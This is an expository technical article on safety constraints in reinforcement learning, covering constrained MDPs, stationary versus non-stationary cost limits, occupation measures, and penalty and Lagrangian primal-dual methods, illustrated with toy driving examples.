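# Stationary and non-stationary safety constraints in reinforcement learning

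## Reinforcement learning, costs and limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Whatever the agent acts on, such as a road, a power grid or a patient, is its environment. Learning to maximize reward does not reliably make an agent safe. For example, a robot rewarded only for speed will learn to avoid collisions only to the extent that they slow it down. A safety constraint limits what the agent may do while it pursues reward. Researchers call a constraint stationary if it stays fixed, like the maximum torque of a motor, and non-stationary if it changes with the stage of a task or from one run to the next, as the speed limit changes along a road. This difference affects how an agent can learn to respect the constraint.

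### States, actions and policies

At each time step, the agent observes a state, which describes its situation (for a vehicle, this might be its position, speed and distance to the car ahead), and picks an action. The environment returns a numerical reward and a new state, both of which may depend partly on chance. The state must contain everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next. This is called the Markov property, and a decision problem that has it is a Markov decision process, or MDP. If a limit depends on the time or the harm done so far, a state that omits that information can lack this property.

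A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: for each state it gives the probability of each action. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy sometimes draws lots. Learning consists in changing the policy in the light of the rewards that come in. Many tasks fall into episodes, separate runs that end and start afresh, such as a game of chess or a single drive across town. Write $H$ for the number of steps in an episode, and $s_h$ and $a_h$ for the state and action at step $h$. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the greatest expected total reward,

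$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \gamma^{h-1}\, r(s_h, a_h)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ denotes the average over all episodes that could occur under $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. For a task that never ends, a discount factor below 1 keeps the sum finite. For short episodes, $\gamma$ can be 1, which makes all steps count equally.

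### The constrained problem

The usual way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Besides the reward, the environment now returns a cost $c(s,a)$ at each step, a number that measures how unsafe the state or action is. It might be 1 on entering a dangerous state and 0 otherwise, or it might measure damage or fuel. The designer sets a limit $d$, and the problem becomes

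$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_c$ is the same sum as $J_r$ with cost in place of reward. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. A policy that meets every limit is feasible, and the agent wants the feasible policy with the most reward. (Some papers turn the signs round. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, require a total "utility" to stay above a threshold, which comes to the same thing.)

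An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but a CMDP may not. Suppose a robot makes a single choice between a short cut, with reward 1 and cost 1, and a detour, with reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.9. Always taking the short cut breaks the limit, so the best permitted deterministic policy is the detour, with reward 0. Taking the short cut with probability 0.9 gives an expected reward of 0.9 and exactly meets the limit. As Ding and Lavaei note, the loss from insisting on a deterministic policy can be as large as the gap between the best policy and the worst. But a robot that chooses at random whether to take the costly action may be undesirable, which is one reason to consider constraints on something other than an average.

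### How strict a constraint can be

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven common formulations. The four below show how much the strictness can vary. These descriptions assume that costs are never negative and leave out discounting.

The most common is a limit on the expected total cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\right] \le d.$$

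A limit on expected cumulative cost suits fuel use, wear and any other harm that accumulates and that the designer is willing to average over episodes. Its weakness is that low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. A policy with a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 10 in the tenth has an expected total cost of 1, so it meets a limit of 1. *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a similar criticism, that a cumulative limit accepts some violations as long as there are not too many.

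Where a single failure is the thing to avoid, the designer can mark out a set of unsafe states $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ and limit the probability of ever entering it:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[\,s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for at least one } h\,\right] \le \delta.$$

Control engineers call this a joint chance constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a spacecraft crashing on landing, a walking robot falling and a portfolio going bankrupt. A limit on the probability of being unsafe at each separate step is far weaker, though the two are easily confused. If the chance of being unsafe is 1% at each of 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one unsafe step is about 63%. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) argue in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that a guarantee on the whole trajectory is generally more meaningful for tasks of finite length.

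A third formulation keeps the total cost but drops the averaging:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h) \le d\right] = 1.$$

A constraint can require every episode to keep its total cost within the limit, regardless of chance. A policy that incurs a cost of 10 in one episode out of ten then violates a limit of 1.

Finally, the limit can apply at every step, again with certainty:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[\,c(s_h,a_h) \le \ell\,\right] = 1 \quad \text{for every } h.$$

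The symbol $\ell$ denotes a limit on the cost of a single step, while $d$ denotes a limit on the total cost. Robot joint torque, distance to the car in front and drug dosage all need per-step limits, because even one violation can cause damage that later caution cannot undo. Kushwaha and colleagues consider per-step constraints much harder to handle than total-cost constraints, because the policy must stay within the safe region at every step, regardless of random outcomes.

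Some of these constraints imply others. If no episode ever costs more than $d$, then the average episode doesn't either, so the certain total-cost constraint implies the expected one. A per-step limit of $\ell$ keeps the total to at most $H\ell$, but the converse is false, because an episode can stay within a total of $H\ell$ and still incur all of it in one dangerous step. All four constraints are equivalent when the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere and every limit is zero, since each then requires the agent never to be in an unsafe state. Otherwise, the choice among them depends on what the designer is willing to tolerate.

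Wachi and colleagues observe that constraints that must hold with certainty usually bring more safety but less reward than constraints on an average. One compromise is to limit the conditional value at risk, a measure common in finance, which here is the mean cost over the worst few per cent of episodes.

### From an expected count to a probability

A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of ever being unsafe. The argument is short. Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. Then

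$$\mathbb{P}_\pi[N \ge 1] \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{P}_\pi[s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}}] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[N].$$

The inequality is the union bound (Boole's inequality). The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. The equality holds because each step adds 1 to the count if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the average of such a variable is the probability that it equals 1. So a policy that averages at most 0.05 unsafe steps per episode has at most a 5% chance of taking any unsafe step in an episode.

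This is useful because the probability is hard to work with directly. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) describes the joint chance constraint as generally nonconvex and intractable, and reports that earlier methods therefore constrained the bound instead. *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* adds that there was no ready formula for the gradient of the probability, which gives the direction in which to adjust the policy to make it safer. An expected total cost has the same form as an expected total reward, so the standard gradient formulas apply to it.

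The argument holds only if the discount factor on cost is 1, as it is in the version that Wachi and colleagues prove. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation at step 30 counts for only $0.9^{29}$, or about 0.047. A policy that is certain to be unsafe at step 30 and safe at all other steps would therefore satisfy a discounted limit of 0.05.

The converse fails. Suppose a drone strays into forbidden airspace in one episode out of twenty, and each time it does so it stays there for 100 steps. The probability of ever being unsafe is 0.05, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 5. In general

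$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[N] = \mathbb{P}_\pi[N \ge 1] \times \mathbb{E}_\pi[N \mid N \ge 1],$$

where the last factor is the average number of unsafe steps in those episodes that have any. That factor can be as large as $H$, so a probability limit of $\delta$ guarantees only that the expected count is at most $H\delta$. The probability and the expected count agree when an episode can contain no more than one unsafe step, for instance because failure ends it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same verdict on the two formulations: a suitable limit on expected cost can imply the probability limit, but they are not equivalent.

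Because of this gap, using the bound can rule out policies that are safe enough. A designer who wants a 5% guarantee, and enforces it by holding the expected count to 0.05, must reject the drone's policy even though it meets the 5% target exactly. Under that limit, excursions of 100 steps would be acceptable only if they happened in at most one episode in 2,000. Schmid and colleagues note that such approximations are conservative, especially over long horizons. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives theoretical bounds indicating that working with the probability directly yields a better trade-off between reward and safety.

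The direct route also has a drawback. Schmid and colleagues add one binary variable to the state, which starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 when the trajectory leaves the safe set. After that, the episode can no longer count as safe, so the optimal policy optimises only the ordinary objective. An expected count, by contrast, still penalises every further unsafe step. This difference is irrelevant if the first breach is a crash, but after an overdose, avoiding a second one surely matters. Schmid and colleagues call the resulting policies "controversial" for many applications, since an optimal policy may favour actions that are likely to violate safety when all the safe ones do badly on the ordinary objective.

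### Where a constraint acts

A designer can apply a safety constraint in three ways. The first is to subtract the cost, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the reward, so that the agent maximises what is left. The second is to keep the cost separate in the optimisation problem and search for the best policy within a cost limit. Algorithms often do this with a multiplier, a weight on cost that they adjust as they learn. The third is to place a shield between the policy and the world, which checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would break the constraint.

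A small task can be used to compare these approaches. A vehicle takes ten steps, and at each step it chooses fast, with reward 1 and cost 1, or slow, with reward 0 and cost 0. There is no discounting, the road is the same throughout, and a choice at one step does not affect the options at the next. Each unit of reward adds one unit of cost, so what the vehicle should do depends only on how large the cost limit is, whether it applies to the total or to each step, and whether it changes along the way.

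### Safety during learning and after it

Each of the four formulas is a condition on one policy, but a learning agent goes through many policies before it converges on a final one. Safety after convergence means that the final policy meets the limit, while safety during learning means that every policy the agent tries on the way meets it as well. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as both.

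Most algorithms for the standard CMDP do not guarantee safety during training. Among the algorithms in Wachi and colleagues' table that learn by acting under a constraint on expected total cost, only DOPE has such a guarantee. Nearly all the table's algorithms for a constraint that must hold with certainty at every step have one. Part of the reason is that the agent has to run episodes to estimate an average over them, and it may exceed the cost limit while doing so. An agent also cannot tell that an action is safe if neither it nor its designer knows anything about the action's cost. A guarantee from the first episode therefore requires prior knowledge, such as a model of the environment or a starting policy that is already safe.

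Theorists often settle for something in between, and measure how much violation piles up over the whole of learning. If $\pi_m$ is the policy in episode $m$ and there are $M$ episodes, the measure that Ding and Lavaei use becomes, for a cost with a fixed limit,

$$\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(J_c(\pi_m) - d\bigr)\right]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Note that the sum lets episodes cancel. An episode that goes 3 over the limit and another that stays 3 under it give a total violation of zero. Ding and Lavaei defend this with the case of supply chains and energy systems, where it is enough for supply and demand to balance in the long run. It is a much less natural measure for collisions.

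Another option is to train the agent on records of past behaviour instead of in the real environment. Wachi and colleagues point out that this offline training itself poses essentially no risk. But the final policy must still meet its limit in use, and the agent has had no chance to test it there.

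## What makes a constraint stationary or non-stationary

Suppose the speed limit on a delivery route drops halfway along, and the city plans to lower it everywhere next spring. A learning vehicle encounters the halfway drop on every trip and can practise for it. The citywide change happens once, and past trips give the vehicle no practice with the new limit. A useful definition therefore needs two counters, $h$ for the step within an episode (here, a trip) and $m$ for the episode.

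### The definition

Write $c_h^m(s,a)$ for the cost of action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ of episode $m$, and $\ell_h^m$ for the limit on cost at that step. A per-step constraint then takes one of these forms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{stationary:}\quad & c(s_h,a_h) \le \ell \\
\text{step-dependent:}\quad & c_h(s_h,a_h) \le \ell_h \\
\text{drifting:}\quad & c_h^m(s_h,a_h) \le \ell_h^m
\end{aligned}
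$$

The same scheme covers the other kinds of constraint. A limit $d^m$ on total cost applies to the whole episode, so it can vary with the episode $m$ but not with the step $h$. The costs that make up the total can vary with both. An unsafe set can vary with either. In general, a constraint is stationary if no part of it depends on $h$ or $m$, step-dependent if some part depends on $h$ but none on $m$, and drifting if any part depends on $m$.

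Suppose the vehicle that chooses fast or slow on each of ten steps covers one stretch of road per step. A limit of 1 at every step of every trip is stationary. If the last five stretches run past a school, the limit might be 1 for steps 1 to 5 and 0 for steps 6 to 10, which makes the constraint step-dependent. If roadworks shift the slow stretch from week to week, the constraint drifts.

Ding and Lavaei allow rewards, utilities and dynamics to vary with both the step and the episode, but the threshold to vary only with the episode. They measure change by comparing each step with the same step of the previous episode, so a constraint that varies within an episode, however sharply, counts as unchanged if it repeats in every episode. Of the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues list, two allow the threshold to vary with the step, and none has an episode index.

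The cost function, the limit and the unsafe set can each change. A drone's noise may disturb more people at night (cost function), a regulator may tighten an emissions cap (limit), and a crane may sweep across a factory floor (unsafe set). But a change in one part can sometimes be rewritten as a change in another. The constraint $c(s,a) \le \ell_h$ is the same as $c(s,a) - \ell_h \le 0$, which has a fixed limit and a changing cost. Two changes can also cancel, as when a designer switches both the speedometer and the speed limit from miles to kilometres. So it is best to call a constraint stationary if it can be written in terms of the given states and actions without either index.

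It can matter to a learner, though, which part of the constraint changes. Ding and Lavaei assume that the agent knows the threshold for each episode but observes utility only for the state-action pairs it visits. The agent can therefore respond to a new threshold immediately, but it has to discover a change in the cost function by acting.

### Dynamics, policies and history

A constraint can stay fixed while the environment changes. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, defines non-stationarity as a change, from one task to another, in the distribution of at least one component of the decision problem. One such component is the dynamics, the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. Suppose a vehicle is limited to an average of 0.05 skids per trip. On a dry road, each fast step has a 0.5% chance of causing a skid,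 so ten fast steps exactly meet the limit. On ice the chance is 2%, so the vehicle can take an average of only two and a half fast steps per trip. The constraint is stationary, but the change in dynamics shrinks the set of feasible policies, so a policy that was safe on a dry road can violate the same constraint on ice.

The designer could instead have defined the cost of a fast step as the chance of a skid. The cost would then rise from 0.005 to 0.02, making the constraint non-stationary. Both descriptions permit the same policies. So even if a constraint is called stationary, a policy that satisfied it yesterday may not satisfy it today.

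The word "stationary" also describes policies, which are the agent's rules for acting rather than the constraints it has to obey. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, calls a policy Markov if it depends only on the present state and the time, and stationary if it depends only on the present state. This vocabulary causes confusion. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, explain in a footnote that their policies are "non-stationary" because they consider accumulated cost, and that elsewhere the word usually refers to a changing environment.

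A cost can depend on history even when the constraint never changes. For example, if a motor overheats after three consecutive steps at full power, whether another step at full power is safe depends on the two steps before it. If the state contains only position and speed, no function $c(s,a)$ can express this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) attributes such cases to an incomplete state description.

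Their remedy is to train a recurrent neural network on stretches of behaviour labelled safe or unsafe. The network reads each stretch step by step, keeps a running summary, and learns to predict the labels. At each step it outputs the logarithm of the probability that the step is safe, and the sum of these scores rates the whole trajectory. A single very unsafe step can make the sum low, which fits their definition of a safe trajectory as one with no unsafe stretch. The policy then receives the running summary along with the state. In their experiments, a policy given only the state could not fully comply with the constraint. In the motor example, a thermometer reading might serve the same purpose as the summary.

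### When a fixed constraint needs a changing policy

In one important class of problems, a stationary constraint does go with a stationary policy. The task never ends, the dynamics are fixed, reward and cost share a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, and the constraint limits expected total cost. To see why, take any policy, however it varies with time, and add up the discounted probability of each state and action:

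$$x(s,a) = \sum_{h=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{h-1}\, \mathbb{P}_\pi[s_h = s,\, a_h = a].$$

This is the policy's occupation measure. It determines both totals, since the expected reward is $\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and the expected cost is $\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. Now build a stationary policy that chooses $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$. With $\rho(s')$ for the probability of starting in $s'$ and $P$ for the dynamics, the original measure satisfies

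$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \rho(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

The stationary policy's occupation measure satisfies the same equation, with the same proportions of actions in each state. With those proportions fixed, the equation has only one solution, because $\gamma$ is below 1. So the stationary policy has the same occupation measure as the time-varying one, and hence the same reward and cost.

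*Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* uses occupation measures to show that stationary policies are optimal for discounted constrained problems with countably many states and actions, and finds them with a linear program. Feinberg and Jaśkiewicz (2018), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, give conditions under which randomised stationary policies also suffice in far more general spaces, even with unbounded rewards. The policy may have to randomise, but according to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, some optimal stationary policy for a problem with $K$ constraints needs at most $K$ more actions than a deterministic one would use. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* similarly shows that the agent never needs to randomise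 in more than $K$ states if every deterministic policy leads to a single recurrent set of states.

An unconstrained problem of this kind has a policy that is best from every starting state, but a constrained one may not. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a constrained problem with two states in which the best stationary policy depends on how likely the agent is to start in each. A delivery company that moves its depot may therefore need a new policy, even if the roads and rules stay the same.

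The argument fails for finite episodes because no step follows the last one, so the balance equation no longer holds. Suppose a robot at a depot can set out across a yard at a cost of 1, and returns on the next step with a reward of 1. An episode lasts three steps, there is no discounting, and the expected total cost must not exceed 1. A policy that depends on the time step can set out at step 1, return at step 2 and stay put at step 3, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. A stationary policy must set out from the depot with the same probability $p$ at every step, including the last, when the robot incurs the cost but has no time to collect the reward. Its expected cost is $3p - 2p^2 + p^3$, which reaches the limit at $p \approx 0.43$. Its expected reward, $2p - p^2$, is then only about 0.68.

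Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2024) write in the introduction to *e-COP* that the optimal policy in an episodic problem is always time-dependent. "Always" is too strong, and they later write "generally". If the ten-step vehicle has a limit of 5 on expected total cost, for example, driving fast with probability one half at every step is optimal, and that policy is stationary. But optimal policies in episodic problems generally depend on time, so the paper's algorithm learns a separate policy for each step.

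Discounting can also make the best policy depend on time, even in a task that never ends. Suppose a vehicle chooses fast or slow at every step forever, with the same rewards and costs as before, but reward is discounted by 0.9 and cost by 0.5, and the discounted total cost must not exceed 1. Driving fast at step 1 costs 1, as much as driving fast at every later step combined, since $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 1$. The best policy is therefore to drive slowly at step 1 and fast at every later step, for a discounted reward of 9. Under a stationary policy, the vehicle can drive fast only half the time, for a discounted reward of 5.

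Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz worked out much of the theory of such problems. Their *Mixed Criteria* explains how different rates arise. For example, interest rates may determine how a firm discounts money, while production costs fall at an unrelated rate as workers learn. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that if any policy is feasible, there is an optimal one that may vary with time and randomise at first but is stationary and deterministic from some step onward. In the example, that step is the second. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* provides an algorithm for this case, minimising one discounted cost subject to a limit on another. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that when an agent maximises a sum of rewards with different discount factors, there may be no stationary policy close to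 optimal, even with finitely many states and actions and with randomisation allowed.

Risk is another reason for a policy to change during an episode. Yang and colleagues compared two classes of policy in a small ten-step environment where the best unconstrained policy had an expected reward of 25 and an expected cost of 25. They set a limit of 15 on average cost, taking the average first over all episodes, then over the highest-cost half, and then over the highest-cost tenth. The best stationary policies had expected rewards of 15.00, 12.07 and 9.40. Policies that also used the rank of the cost so far among its possible values had expected rewards of 15.00, 14.40 and 13.93. The limit stayed fixed throughout each comparison. An agent that has incurred little cost can take risks that an agent near the limit cannot, but a stationary policy must treat the two alike whenever they are in the same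 state. This made no difference in their environment when the average covered all episodes, because low-cost episodes could offset high-cost ones. These results come from one toy problem, so the sizes of the gaps should not be taken as typical.

### Hard cases

A speed limit that depends on location is stationary if the vehicle's position is part of the state. The cost is the amount by which the vehicle exceeds the local limit, and the permitted cost is always zero. Wachi and colleagues mention a speed limit that changes during driving as a use for constraint limits indexed by step. Indexing by step works only if the vehicle reaches each stretch of road at the same step on every trip. If the designer ties a school zone's limit to steps 60 to 70 and traffic delays the vehicle until step 75, the limit will have lapsed when the vehicle arrives.

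How a limit set by time of day is classified depends on when episodes start. If every trip starts at eight o'clock, a limit that applies from half past eight is step-dependent. If trips start at different hours, the limit at step 30 differs between trips, so the constraint drifts under the definition. Adding the time of day to the state makes the constraint stationary. Adding a step counter would not be enough, because the same step can fall at different hours.

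A new law that cuts the speed limit from 50 to 30 causes drift, even though the constraint is stationary before the change and again after it. But if the vehicle reads road signs and its state includes the posted limit, "do not exceed the posted limit" is a stationary constraint that the new law doesn't change. Even with this constraint, the vehicle may drive badly at first because it has never seen a sign with 30 on it.

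Whether collision avoidance in changing weather is a stationary constraint depends on how the designer assigns the cost. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If ice cuts its braking to 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres. If the designer assigns the cost to collisions, the constraint stays fixed while the dynamics change. If the designer assigns it to gaps shorter than the current stopping distance, the constraint drifts unless the car can measure its grip. With speed $v$ and available braking $b$ in the state, the gap needed to stop before a stationary obstacle, ignoring reaction time, is always $v^2/(2b)$, so the constraint is stationary again. The gap rule also lets the agent learn that it is following too closely without crashing.

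### A label relative to the state description

In each of these cases, whether the constraint is stationary depends on what the agent can observe. Tomashevskiy makes the related point that when the agent sees only part of the state, non-stationarity can be viewed as the agent's understanding of the environment rather than a property of the environment itself. So it makes little sense to ask whether a constraint is stationary without saying what the state contains.

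For a step-dependent constraint, there is always a state description that makes it stationary. Replace the state $s$ by the pair $(s,h)$, let the second entry go up by one at each step, and define

$$\tilde{c}\bigl((s,h),a\bigr) = c_h(s,a) - \ell_h.$$

The constraint becomes $\tilde{c} \le 0$, with no index. A policy that is stationary in the pair $(s,h)$ is a time-dependent policy in $s$, so the agent has no fewer policies to choose from. The number of states grows by a factor of up to $H$. This equivalence does not establish whether an agent learns well with a clock or a stage label.

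Feinberg and Shwartz use the same construction to turn problems with several discount factors into ordinary discounted ones, and Carmon writes it out. In the example with rates of 0.9 and 0.5, one can discount everything by 0.9 and multiply the cost at step $h$ by $(5/9)^{h-1}$ without changing the total. A fixed cost with its own discount rate is thus equivalent to a step-dependent cost under the common rate, which is why the optimal policy had to depend on the time step.

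Drift can be handled the same way. Replacing $s$ with $(s,h,m)$, which adds the episode number to the state, formally makes every drifting constraint stationary. But this barely helps a learner, because it never visits the same state in two episodes. Suppose a vehicle passes the same junction at step 6 of each of 1,000 trips. It has 1,000 observations of a single state if the state includes only the junction and the step, but one observation of each of 1,000 states if the episode number is added. What it learns in one episode then doesn't apply to any other.

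The key factor is therefore whether a value recurs. The step number repeats in every episode and the time of day repeats every day, but the episode number never repeats, and neither does the step number in a task that never ends. Feinberg and Shwartz can still use a clock that never repeats because they compute policies from a known model, which requires no repeated trials. An agent that has to learn costs from experience cannot use such a clock, because it needs repeated trials.

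Extra structure that connects episodes can answer this objection, and the most helpful kind is a context that recurs. In the hidden-mode model that Tomashevskiy describes, the environment switches among a known number of stationary modes that the agent does not observe directly. The mode replaces the episode number in the state and, unlike the episode number, it recurs. If the modes are dry, wet and icy roads, the agent can pool its data from all icy days, provided it can recognise or forecast ice.

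Slow change also helps, because old data remain approximately right. Tomashevskiy models rewards and dynamics that may vary only gradually between episodes. If we extend this assumption to cost, so that no action's cost changes by more than 0.01 per episode, an exact measurement from five episodes ago is off by at most 0.05. An agent therefore stays safe if it keeps the measured cost at least 0.05 below the limit. Ding and Lavaei make a weaker assumption, a variation budget that bounds the total change over all episodes. This allows a few large jumps, such as one caused by a new law. But a jump could come in any episode, so the budget cannot justify a fixed margin in any particular one.

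A third possibility is that the change follows a pattern. Tomashevskiy cites a model in which hidden parameters vary from episode to episode and the agent learns to predict their next values. This approach would suit brake wear that grows steadily with mileage. The episode number, or better, the mileage, is useful in this case because a rule fitted to past episodes also applies to the next one while the pattern holds. An agent that relies on the rule can break the limit in the first episode in which the pattern fails.

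## Penalties and multipliers for a constraint that never changes

Many of the best-known algorithms in safe reinforcement learning assume a single limit on expected total cost that stays the same in every episode. The simplest approach uses a fixed penalty weight $w$ and trains the agent on the reward $r(s,a) - w\,c(s,a)$ with any ordinary learning algorithm. But the designer knows only the limit and has to guess $w$.

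### Why a fixed penalty is hard to set

Penalty weights can be hard to choose. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot maximised reward but incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, argue that tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem, because no simple relation links a weight to the cost of the policy it produces.

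In some problems, no penalty weight reliably leads the agent to an optimal permitted policy. Suppose the ten-step vehicle's expected total cost must be at most 3. Let $n$ be the expected number of fast steps. Expected reward and expected cost both equal $n$, so the best permitted policies have $n = 3$. Under a penalty weight $w$, the agent maximises $(1-w)n$. If $w$ is below 1, it always goes fast, at a cost of 10. If $w$ is above 1, it always goes slow and earns no reward. If $w$ equals 1, every policy scores 0, so the agent is indifferent between the optimal policies and those that break the limit.

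The vehicle is an extreme case, because going fast is worth the same on every stretch. Suppose instead that the reward for going fast fell in steps of 0.1, from 1.0 on the first stretch to 0.1 on the tenth. A weight of 0.75 would lead the vehicle to go fast on exactly the first three stretches, at a cost of 3. But if the limit were 3.5, the vehicle should also go fast on the fourth stretch half the time. Only a weight of 0.7 makes this optimal, and at that weight any other probability of going fast on the fourth stretch is equally good.

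Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, expect such cases to be widespread. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much time as possible at a point between them. Depending on the weights, the agent visits the middle point every other step, stays in one region forever, or scores the same under every policy. They argue more generally that an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, so if every optimal policy of the constrained problem randomises, any weight that makes one of them best also makes some deterministic policy equally good. The weight then can't single out the policy the designer wants.

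### From the limit to a multiplier

Instead of guessing the weight, an algorithm can search for it. The starting point is the Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier. For a fixed $\lambda$, this differs from a penalised reward with weight $\lambda$ only by the constant $\lambda d$, so the same policies maximise both. Wachi and colleagues point out that reward and cost must share a discount factor for the two to combine into one ordinary reward in this way.

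Now hold the policy fixed and let $\lambda$ vary. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising $\lambda$ lowers $\mathcal{L}$ without end. If the policy meets the limit, the lowest value of $\mathcal{L}$ is $J_r(\pi)$, which it takes at $\lambda = 0$. So the constrained problem is the same as $\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$. The dual problem reverses the order:

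$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; g(\lambda), \qquad g(\lambda) = \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda).$$

The dual problem is easier because ordinary reinforcement learning can compute $g(\lambda)$, which leaves only one number, $\lambda$, to find. Let $P^\star$ be the highest reward among policies that meet the limit. Any such policy has $-\lambda(J_c(\pi) - d) \ge 0$, so its Lagrangian is at least its reward. Hence $g(\lambda) \ge P^\star$ for every $\lambda \ge 0$, which is called weak duality. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these upper bounds.

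For the vehicle, $\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)n + 3\lambda$. The best choice is $n = 10$ when $\lambda$ is below 1 and $n = 0$ when it is above, which gives

$$g(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 10 - 7\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \le 1,\\ 3\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \ge 1. \end{cases}$$

The lowest point is at $\lambda = 1$, where $g = 3$, the best permitted reward. In general $g$ is convex, because it is the maximum of functions that are straight lines in $\lambda$, so an algorithm can find the minimum by going downhill. Where one policy $\pi_\lambda$ maximises the Lagrangian, the slope is $d - J_c(\pi_\lambda)$. For the vehicle, this is $-7$ to the left of 1 and $+3$ to the right. A downhill step of size $\eta$ is therefore

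$$\lambda_{k+1} = \bigl[\lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\bigr]_+ .$$

The multiplier rises when the policy's cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. In the version that Paternain and colleagues analyse, the agent learns a policy for the current multiplier, measures its cost, updates the multiplier and starts again. Training to completion each time takes a lot of computation, so most algorithms adjust the policy a little between updates instead. These algorithms are called primal-dual methods.

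*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the multiplier at the optimum as a shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable value improves as the constraint loosens. Raising the vehicle's limit from 3 to 4 lets it earn 1 more, which matches $\lambda = 1$.

### Strong duality and its conditions

Strong duality means that the dual minimum equals $P^\star$, as it does for the vehicle. It is not automatic, because reward and cost are generally not convex functions of the policy. Paternain and colleagues proved it for discounted tasks that never end and have bounded rewards and costs, provided that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit (strict feasibility, or Slater's condition).

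Their proof relies on occupation measures. Let $P(x)$ be the best reward attainable with a limit of $x$. Take the best policies for two different limits and average their occupation measures. Some policy has exactly this average as its own occupation measure, so it also has the average reward and the average cost. It follows that $P$ is concave, meaning that each further loosening of the limit brings no more reward than the last. A concave curve lies on or below a straight line that touches it at $d$. If the slope of that line is $\lambda^\star$, then every policy satisfies

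$$J_r(\pi) \;\le\; P\bigl(J_c(\pi)\bigr) \;\le\; P^\star + \lambda^\star\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda^\star) \le P^\star$ for every policy, so $g(\lambda^\star) \le P^\star$. Weak duality gives the reverse inequality, so $g(\lambda^\star) = P^\star$. Strict feasibility ensures that $d$ is not at the left-hand end of the curve, where the only touching line might be vertical.

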